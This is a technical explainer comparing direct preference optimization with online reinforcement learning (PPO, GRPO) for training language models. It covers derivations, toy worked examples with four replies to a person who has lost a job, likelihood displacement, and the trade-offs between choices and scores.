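# Direct preference optimization and online reinforcement learning as ways to distil a language model's behaviour

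## What it means to distil behaviour from choices or from scores

Distillation means training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible outputs. In everyday use, according to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training, the word means training a weaker model on text written by a stronger one. Developers mostly do this to move a large model's skills into a cheaper one. Distillation can also combine several specialist models into one, or teach a model to do without extra context what it could previously do only with that context in its prompt (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

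A teacher can also judge replies instead of writing them, either by picking the better of two or by scoring a single one, and a student can learn from those judgements. Two methods dominate this kind of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, trains the student on a stored set of reply pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected reply. In online reinforcement learning, the student writes its own replies during training, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. The two methods differ in several respects at once, so when their results differ, it is hard to tell why.

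### The model as a policy

A language model builds a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply y to a prompt x gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole reply. In reinforcement learning, a rule that maps situations to probabilities of actions is called a policy. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Behaviour here means the distribution π, so distilling a behaviour means changing the student's distribution.

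Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to imitate a set of example replies by raising the log-probability of every token in them. SFT usually comes first, and later stages start from the model it produces. A frozen copy of that model commonly serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which the student should stay close to.

A reward r(x, y) is a number given to a reply y to a prompt x, and training tries to raise it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the student π has drifted from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the replies the student writes. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the student puts more probability on replies that the reference policy seldom writes. Swapping the two policies gives a different number, because the average then runs over the reference policy's replies.

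Put together, these pieces give the standard objective:

average reward of the student's replies − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises the student for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the student may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. They derived DPO from this same objective, so if DPO and reinforcement learning produce different students, the cause must be something other than the objective.

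### Writing, choosing and scoring

A teacher that writes replies gives the student text to imitate, which shows the teacher's standards only by example. A teacher that chooses compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes the resulting data as triplets of prompt, chosen reply and rejected reply. A teacher that scores gives each reply a number. A frozen model that chooses or scores is usually called a judge.

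Anyone with scores can produce choices by comparing them, but a single choice is not enough to recover the scores. It doesn't show how much better the chosen reply was, or whether both replies were good or both bad.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of converting scores into choices. For open-ended requests, one reward model scored every reply. The reinforcement learning runs trained on the raw scores. The DPO runs used the highest-scoring reply to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discarded the scores. For mathematics, a program marked answers right or wrong, and each DPO pair consisted of one right and one wrong reply drawn at random. The conversion loses less information here. When a score can only be 0 or 1, both scores can be recovered from the labels "chosen" and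 "rejected", and only the number of right replies among the samples is lost. Turning scores into choices should therefore lose more information when the scores are graded, and more still when each score combines several qualities.

Some researchers also see the restriction to choices as a practical problem. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes binary preferences as a bottleneck in using language models as annotators, and proposes training on numerical rewards from those models instead.

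A student can learn at least as much by imitating a strong model's replies as by training on its choices. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared two pipelines that used GPT-4 in these different roles. In one, the student first imitated replies by the weaker GPT-3.5 and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's choices. In the other, it simply imitated GPT-4's replies. Imitation matched or beat the longer pipeline for every base model tested, even though GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which ought to have favoured a student trained on its preferences. One likely reason is that the pairs in the longer pipeline came from GPT-3.5 and the student, so GPT-4 could pick the better of two weak replies but could not supply a stronger one. These models are old, and the finding may not carry over to current ones. But GPT-4's choices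 had looked valuable partly because the text used for imitation was poor, and the same confusion can arise with other models.

### Three questions inside one comparison

"DPO versus reinforcement learning" sounds like a question about loss functions, the formulas that training minimises. In practice a switch from one to the other tends to change three things together:

- who writes the training replies
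- what signal comes with them
- which loss turns the signal into an update

In a typical offline DPO run, some model writes the replies before training begins, and the student learns from stored choices between them. In a typical reinforcement learning run, the student writes new replies during training and a judge scores them. If the reinforcement learning run produces the better student, the cause might be who wrote the replies, when they were written, or the use of scores instead of choices.

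*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the algorithms in the table below, separates methods in nearly this way, into data source, reward function and algorithm. It treats all of these methods as ways to raise or lower the log-probability of tokens in some set of replies. They differ in where the replies come from and in the coefficient that multiplies each change. For SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token, so training only raises these log-probabilities. A method with a reward or a rejected reply can also lower them. Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, uses a similar split and adds the source of the prompts.

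Five methods illustrate how the answers combine. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are common algorithms for online reinforcement learning. Both use a policy gradient, an update that makes a sampled reply more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. In on-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes it, the student writes a reply and the teacher grades each token.

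| Method | Who writes the training replies? | What signal comes with them? | Which loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A teacher model or a person, before training | None beyond the text: every token counts as correct | Cross-entropy, which raises the log-probability of each token |
| Offline DPO | The reference policy or some other model, before training | A stored choice between two replies | DPO loss |
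| Online DPO | The current student | A fresh choice between two replies | DPO loss |
| PPO or GRPO | The current student | A number, usually one per reply | Policy gradient with a limit on the size of each update |
| On-policy distillation | The current student | A number per token: how much likelier the teacher finds it than the student does | KL divergence of student from teacher, often through a policy gradient |

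Online DPO applies the DPO loss to replies the student writes during training, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between offline DPO and online reinforcement learning. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. At each step the current student writes two replies, a judge model picks one, and the ordinary DPO update follows. Comparing offline with online DPO can therefore hold the loss fixed, and comparing online DPO with GRPO can hold the writer of the replies fixed. These comparisons also need to control for other differences. In the paper's experiments, the offline runs used human preferences and the online runs used a model's, so the labeller changed along with the writer.

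Training can also fall between offline and online. Lanchantin and colleagues let a copy of the student write the replies and refreshed that copy every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy is never refreshed. They call anything in between semi-online. They ran DPO at several settings of s and GRPO at s = 1, which is much closer to a clean design than comparing two finished pipelines.

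Within distillation proper, the choice of who writes the text can similarly be separated from the choice of loss. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) always used the teacher's next-token probabilities as the signal, but varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the text and, independently, the direction of the KL divergence used as the loss. Earlier work had mostly paired the teacher's text with the direction that averages over the teacher's tokens, and the student's text with the direction that averages over the student's. In the 2026 runs on mathematics, the direction largely determined how varied and how long the student's output became, regardless of which model wrote the text.

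Offline and online describe whether the replies and judgements arrive before training or during it. On-policy and off-policy describe whose replies they are. On-policy replies come from the current version of the student, and all others are off-policy. The two distinctions often coincide, but not always. Song and Zheng give the case of a judge that re-scores replies by an earlier version of the student, so that the judgements are new but the replies are off-policy.

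Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps that make stored replies off-policy. The initial gap is between the model that wrote the replies and the student at the start of training, and the gradual gap opens as the student changes. When the model that wrote the pairs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend reducing the initial gap by first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen replies, so that it resembles that model. This does not stop the gradual gap from opening later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, rank the origin of the replies above the form of the loss because the origin determines which of the student's mistakes are visible during training.

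### Four replies and one target

An invented example shows the difference between choices and scores. Someone who has just lost a job asks a chatbot what to do next, and a judge scores each of four possible replies from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for warmth. Reply A is sympathetic but nearly useless, B is practical but brisk, C is fairly good on both counts, and D is poor on both.

| Reply | Help | Warmth | Target: the lower score | Probability under the reference policy |
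|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The target for each reply is the lower of its two scores. A rule that turns several scores into one number is called a scalarisation, and the developer's choice of rule can change which reply ranks first. The plain average would put B first, at 0.65 against 0.60 for C, because B's high score for help would make up for its lack of warmth. The minimum doesn't let one score make up for the other, so it puts C first. On this target the reference policy averages 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.315, and it writes C, its best reply, only 15 per cent of the time.

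The judge could instead choose between two replies, always marking the one with the higher target as chosen. A developer stores the results, such as C over B and B over A. Four replies make six possible pairs, which together give the order C, B, A, D. The stored list may well lack some of these pairs, because two independent draws from the reference policy pair C with a different reply only about one time in four.

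Even the full list of choices doesn't record how far apart the scores are, and the standard objective depends on those gaps. With natural logarithms, a student that always writes C has a KL divergence from the reference policy of log(1/0.15) ≈ 1.90, and one that always writes B has a divergence of log(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20. The C student scores 0.2 higher on the target but has 0.69 more divergence, so it does better under the objective whenever β is below about 0.29. If C had instead scored 0.45 on both qualities, all six stored choices would be the same, but its lead over B would shrink to 0.05, and the C student would do better only with β below about 0.07.

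A student trained on this list has no access to the eight scores or the rule that combines them. What facts about the target affect which student is best without affecting the stored list of choices?

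## How direct preference optimization fits a fixed set of choices

For any reward, an exact formula gives the policy that reinforcement learning would ideally reach under the standard objective. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Choices that are evidence about the reward can therefore be used as evidence about the policy. DPO fits the student directly to the stored choices, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

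### From a reward to a loss on pairs

For one prompt x, the standard objective adds up this quantity over all possible replies y:

π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

The policy that maximises the sum is the reference policy reweighted towards high rewards:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that π* really is the maximum, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

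β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the student, and it is largest, at zero, when the student matches π*.

Nobody can compute π* this way for a language model, because Z(x) runs over every reply the model could possibly write. But the same formula, solved for the reward, reads

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to the prompt. The rest of the reward is β times the log of the ratio of the reply's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π / π_ref) the implicit reward of a policy π.

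The derivation also needs a model of how rewards produce choices. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. It gives the probability that reply y₁ beats reply y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule from a chooser who adds independent random noise to each reward and picks the higher total, if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Under this model, disagreement among labels is informative because a nearly even split means the rewards are close.

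Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin m, which measures how much further training has raised the log-probability of the chosen reply y_w than that of the rejected reply y_l:

m = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The model's probability for the stored choice is σ(βm), and the DPO loss is −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs.

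The cancellation does no harm in itself. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best policy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the same fact as a limit on what can be identified from choices. So whether both replies in a pair were good or both were bad matters only relative to the other replies to that prompt.

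Each training step moves the student's parameters in the direction

β σ(−βm) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the parameter change that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket pushes the chosen reply up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−βm) is the probability that the student's implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5, when the student still equals the reference policy, and has fallen to 0.12 by the time βm reaches 2, so pairs that the student already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. No reply outside the pair appears anywhere in the formula.

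### One pair and its many solutions

This example again uses the four replies to the person who has lost a job, with β = 0.1. Suppose for now that the judge is noisy and follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the target as the reward. C scores 0.6 and D scores 0.1, so C wins with probability 0.62. Suppose also that the stored data contain only this pair, labelled many times in that proportion.

The average loss is then lowest when σ(0.1 × m) = 0.62, which means m = 5. The reference policy writes C three times as often as D, and a margin of 5 multiplies those odds by e⁵ ≈ 148, from 3 to about 445. The loss determines only these odds, so any policy that matches them reaches the same minimum, whatever probabilities it gives A and B.

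| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.315 |
| True optimum of the objective | 0.046 | 0.203 | 0.750 | 0.002 | 0.54 |
| Gradient descent on a table of logits | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.694 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| A and B left at their old probabilities | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0004 | 0.34 |

All the policies below the reference policy in this table have the same DPO loss. The true optimum comes from the formula for π*. The policy labelled "gradient descent" comes from a toy student that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each reply and turns the four logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. Training raises C's logit by 2.5 and lowers D's by 2.5. Normalising then reduces the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion, so A stays likelier than B even though B's target is twice A's.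 In the last row, the only change is that probability moves from D to C, and the student ends barely better than it began. A real network could end up with any of these policies or another one, depending on its architecture and training details.

Adding two pairs, C against B and B against A, removes the ambiguity. Both have a gap of 0.2 in the target, so the better reply wins 55 per cent of the time and the right margin is 2. The data now fix three odds, C to D, C to B and B to A, and the only set of four probabilities that has those odds and adds up to 1 is the true optimum. DPO's algebra is therefore sound, and the student fell short on a single pair because of the data. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss in the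 limit of unlimited data has the same optimum as reinforcement learning. The proofs on coverage address which replies the pairs must cover.

The frequencies also have to be accurate. Near an even split, an error of 0.01 in the measured win rate shifts the fitted reward gap by about 0.04. Dividing by β = 0.1 makes that an error of 0.4 in the margin, which changes the odds between the two replies by a factor of 1.5. Measuring a win rate to within 0.01 takes roughly 2,500 independent labels of the same pair, and preference datasets usually have only one label per pair.

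### What a single label leaves out

One label per pair records which reply was chosen but not the size of the difference. Cutting C's target from 0.6 to 0.45 changes none of the stored choices, but at β = 0.1 it moves the best student from writing B 20 per cent of the time and C 75 per cent to writing B 49 per cent and C 40 per cent. The same choices can therefore fit targets whose best students favour different replies.

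The label also doesn't record the reasons for the choice. C beats D on helpfulness, on warmth, on their average and on their minimum, so choosing C over D is consistent with a judge who cares about any of these. Choosing C over B rules out a judge who uses the average or helpfulness alone, but not one who looks only at warmth. Adding a choice of B over A rules out that judge too. A developer who wants the choices to reflect a rule for combining scores therefore needs pairs on which the candidate rules disagree. Experiments with several objectives have tested ways of selecting such pairs.

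Training also changes the probabilities of replies that appear in no pair, because the same parameters produce all replies. The labels don't directly constrain how those probabilities change. In the toy example, the replies in no pair were A and B, but for a real prompt they are nearly everything the student could write.

### When the same reply always wins

The judge introduced with the four replies is not noisy, so C beats D every time. The Bradley–Terry model can match a win rate of 100 per cent only with an infinite reward gap, so the loss −log σ(βm) keeps falling as the margin m grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the loss is therefore minimised when the rejected reply has zero probability, whatever the value of β. When this judge labels all six pairs, the loss pushes the student towards writing only C, although the student that is optimal under the objective would write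 B a fifth of the time.

A noisy judge can produce the same problem when labels are few. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a reply that would win 80 per cent of comparisons in the long run wins all of the first three about half the time. With only one label, one reply always has a perfect record. A network might in principle smooth this out by treating similar pairs alike, but Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, note that policies can have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs, so they can fit each label separately.

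In the extreme case, no reply appears in more than one pair and each reply has its own parameter. Every minimiser of the DPO loss then gives the rejected replies a probability approaching zero, and the only condition on the chosen replies is that their probabilities stay above zero. A student could put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data and still reach the minimum. In this setting, β can slow the approach to that minimum but can't change where training ends up. Stopping early keeps the margins between chosen and rejected replies finite, but then the length of training largely determines how far the student moves from the reference model, which β was supposed to control.

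The infinite margin also explains a recent dispute over whether DPO and reinforcement learning share an objective. DPO compares the student with the reference policy, so a rejected reply can remain more likely than the chosen one even after successful training. With β at 1, the correct margin for B over A is only 0.2, which raises the odds of B to A from 0.6 to 0.73. The reinforcement learning optimum has the same odds, and the derivation of DPO never requires the chosen reply to become the more likely one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods have different objectives when the rejected reply remains more likely. But in their proof the methods diverge because DPO keeps raising the margin without limit, which happens when the same reply wins every comparison. Their result is better read as another consequence of one-sided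 labels than as a flaw in the derivation.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). They show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard objective amounts to maximising the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Moving a win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to them, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. IPO maximises the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its force. For stored pairs this gives a squared loss:

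(m − 1 / (2β))²

With β = 0.1, the loss pulls every margin towards 5 and penalises margins above 5 as well as below it. If C always beat D, a student trained only on that pair would settle at a margin of 5. If C won 62 per cent of the time, the conflicting labels would partly cancel and the margin would settle at about 1.2.

IPO stops the margin from growing without limit, but it does not recover how much better the preferred reply is. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), using one target for all pairs exaggerates small differences and dampens large ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that a fixed margin may also be too small to overturn a strong bias in the reference policy. If the reference policy finds the rejected reply 400 times likelier, a log-probability margin of 5 still leaves it 2.7 times likelier. IPO, like DPO, also constrains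 only the ratio between the two replies, which doesn't keep either probability close to its value under the reference policy, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out.

Fisch and colleagues went back to scores. They train a reward model, use it to score both replies in each stored pair, and fit the student's implicit reward gap to the gap in scores:

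(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βm)²

Here m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, regardless of which a judge preferred. C and D now have a target margin of 5, and C and B a target of 2. With the three linking pairs, scoring each reply once is enough to find the true optimum, without thousands of labels. The target margins are finite because the scores are. The replies can also stay fixed, so a developer can compute all the scores once before training. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy minimising this loss also maximises the standard objective, even for rewards unrelated to the Bradley–Terry model, provided the pairs cover every possible reply. That condition is important because on C and D alone, this loss would leave A and B as undetermined as DPO does.

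In Fisch and colleagues' main experiment, the reward model learned from the same choices as DPO, so it added no new information about the target. They used an "oracle" reward model to label pairs of summaries, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher. When the training set favoured shorter summaries or was evenly balanced, every method that fitted score gaps beat both DPO and IPO when the oracle scored the results. On an ordinary dataset of helpful dialogue, the advantage nearly vanished. Fitting the gaps of a single reward model won 48.2 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2 per cent, while a version with several reward models won 49.7 per cent and lost 46.9 per cent. So an intermediate reward model helps when labels are skewed, probably because it smooths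 over them. The experiment didn't test a teacher that supplies real scores, which would add information that the choices don't contain.

### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

A margin is the difference between two changes in log-probability, so it can grow while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In the four-reply example, a student that writes C with probability 0.0445 and D with probability 0.0001 also has odds of 445 for C over D. If all the remaining probability goes to A, the student averages 0.22 on the target, well below the 0.315 it started from, even though the DPO loss for C and D is at its minimum.

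In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen replies during direct preference optimization. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

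This can happen only when replies share parameters. The toy student has a separate logit for each reply, so an update on C and D always makes C more likely. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with a vector for that token. For one-token answers, DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with what remains. "No" and "Never" share their negation, so what remains can easily align with "Yes".

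Longer replies behave similarly. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal vectors for the two replies, and trained models on subsets of a standard preference dataset sorted by this score. Training on the most similar pairs lowered the probability of the chosen replies, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two texts, a measure suggested in earlier work, did not predict the losses.

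*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts another explanation, based on KL divergence rather than similarity. Suppose the reference policy exactly reproduces the distribution of chosen replies, which is the aim of the preparatory fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues recommend. The average change in the log-probability of chosen replies then equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any movement away from the reference policy lowers their average log-probability. This may account for some of the decline in ordinary training, but it can't account for all of it, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the preparatory stage.

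The amount of harm depends on which replies gain probability. Because DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign. It may be less benign in mathematics, where only a few replies are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning. The most striking damage came when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies. Its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved from refusals to replies that complied.

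A large margin can also hide a milder form of this problem. *ACPO* (2026) found that after DPO training of a vision-language model, the chosen replies had an implicit reward of about +2 and the rejected ones −25. The chosen replies were still likelier than under the reference policy, but their likelihood had been falling since early in training, and almost all of the margin of 27 came from suppressing the rejected replies.

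Proposed remedies change either the pairs or the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, and refusals rose instead of falling. Adding a term that directly raises the log-probability of the chosen replies, as in supervised fine-tuning, also increased refusals, but by less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline in the probability of chosen replies with such a term, but it had no comparison run without the term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a loss called SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference policy for any chosen reply whose probability starts to fall. Under plain DPO, 99.63 per cent of the chosen replies that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21 per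 cent under SquaredPO.

Stopping the decline does not necessarily improve the student. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites Li's 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which beat the original DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

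## How online methods learn from the model's own replies

A DPO update changes the probabilities of two stored replies, whereas online reinforcement learning uses replies that the student generates during training. The online method estimates how a small change in the student's parameters would change the average reward of the student's replies, then moves the parameters in the direction that raises that average fastest.

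### The policy gradient

For one prompt x, the average reward is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible replies y. Its gradient is the sum of r(x, y) × ∇π(y | x), which has far too many terms to compute. The way out, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set it out, is the identity ∇π = π × ∇ log π. With that substitution the gradient becomes

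average over the student's replies of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Training can estimate this average by sampling. The student generates some replies, the judge scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of each reply in proportion to its score. The update uses the score only as a number, so the judge doesn't have to be differentiable. It can be a program, a person or another language model.

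When all rewards are positive, as they are for the four replies to the person who has lost a job, this version pushes up the probability of every reply it samples. Bad replies become less likely only because the probabilities of good ones are pushed up more. Subtracting a constant called the baseline, commonly the average reward for the prompt, lets the update directly lower the probability of a below-average reply. The expected gradient stays the same, because the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the student's own replies is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total is always 1. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the baseline.

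For the toy student with one logit per reply, the gradient on a reply's logit is the reply's probability times its advantage. The table gives the values at the reference policy, where the average target is 0.315, alongside the DPO gradient from a single pair in which C is preferred to D, with β = 0.1.

| Reply | Probability | Advantage | Policy gradient on the logit | DPO gradient from C over D |
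|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.115 | −0.058 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.085 | +0.026 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.285 | +0.043 | +0.050 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.215 | −0.011 | −0.050 |

The overall size of the values in each column depends on the training settings, but the columns also differ in pattern. The policy gradient pushes A down the most. D is a worse reply, but the student writes A ten times as often, so making A rarer improves the average more. Training on the pair with C preferred to D puts no gradient on A or B, although A makes up half of the student's output.

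The policy gradient also depends on the size of the gaps, which stored choices don't record. Cutting C's target from 0.6 to 0.45 lowers the gradient on C from 0.043 to 0.024 and raises the gradient on B from 0.026 to 0.032, so B's gradient is now the larger of the two.

These are exact averages, but a real run must estimate them from samples. The estimate of the gradient on A's logit from a single sampled reply averages −0.058 with or without the baseline. The baseline reduces the standard deviation of that estimate from 0.165 to 0.050, so reaching a given precision takes about one-eleventh as many samples.

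The KL penalty fits into the same scheme by changing each reply's reward to r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Differentiating the penalty adds a term to the gradient, but this term averages to zero for the same reason the baseline term does. At the start the penalty is zero for every reply. As C becomes more common its penalty grows, and the gradient vanishes when all four penalised rewards are equal. With β = 0.1 this happens when C's probability reaches 0.44, which is the optimum of the objective. This method doesn't require choosing informative pairs or estimating win rates, but the student must sample each reply often enough to learn its score.

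### PPO: reusing a batch without moving too far

Sampling replies is slow, so it's wasteful to throw a batch away after one update. But after that update the student is no longer the model that wrote the batch. Proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics and video games, allows several updates per batch and limits how far they can go. Call the policy that wrote the batch π_old. For each token, PPO computes the ratio

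ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

and maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the token's advantage, the function clip holds ρ between the two limits, and ε is typically 0.2. Multiplying by ρ corrects for the change in the token's probability since the student wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to change that probability by more than 20 per cent in the favourable direction. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the student wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the gradient becomes zero once the probability rises to 0.12, and if its advantage is negative, once the probability falls to 0.08. If updates for other tokens have pushed the probability the wrong way, say to 0.07 despite a positive advantage, taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero so that training can correct the error.

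Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Repeated updates without any limit averaged −0.39, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74. The policies were tiny networks, so these results are only weak evidence about language models, but the failure without a limit explains why the clip exists.

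The KL penalty in those robotics runs measured distance from π_old, the policy just before the current round of updates. When developers apply PPO to language models, they usually keep the clip and add a penalty on the distance from π_ref, the frozen starting model. The clip discourages large changes within each round, but small changes can add up over many rounds, so the penalty discourages the student from drifting far from π_ref over the whole run.

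PPO also needs an advantage for each token, while the judge scores only the finished reply. A second trained network, the value model, fills the gap by predicting the final reward from the text so far. Write V for that prediction. The one-step estimate of a token's advantage is

δ = (reward at this token) + V(text after the token) − V(text before it)

Shen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which every token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, −β log(π / π_ref), and the last token's reward also includes the judge's score. If the value model predicts 0.25 for a reply that so far contains only sympathy, and 0.45 once the next token begins a practical suggestion, that token gets about +0.20 in credit long before the judge scores the reply.

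If the value model is wrong, δ is wrong too. If we add all the later δ's to it, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual outcome minus the prediction before the token. That estimate is unbiased but noisy, because it depends on everything the student wrote afterwards. PPO usually uses a compromise called generalised advantage estimation, which also adds the later δ's but multiplies each successive δ by one more factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1.

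A full PPO run therefore uses four models: the student, the value model, the judge and the reference policy. It trains the first two. Shen and colleagues note that the value model has to be about as capable as the student, which roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for training, and that it becomes unreliable when rewards are sparse or can only be 0 or 1.

### GRPO: comparing replies within a group

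Group relative policy optimization drops the value model. For each prompt the student writes a group of G replies, and each reply's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

Â_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. Otherwise, it is close to PPO. It applies the clipped expression to each token, averages over the tokens of each reply and then over the group, and subtracts β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) as a separate term.

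Suppose the student writes four replies to the person who has lost a job, and they are A, A, B and C. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.166. The advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. Training makes A less likely, B slightly more likely and C much more likely. D doesn't appear in the group, and because the four advantages add up to zero, the toy student's logit for D doesn't change.

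Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the relative gaps within a group but removes their absolute size. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 would give the same four advantages, so a prompt on which the replies barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ a lot. With a group of two, the formula always gives +1 and −1, however far apart the scores are, so GRPO uses only which reply scored higher. When a judge gives several scores per reply, the developer has to decide whether to combine them before or after this division, and the order can change the advantages.

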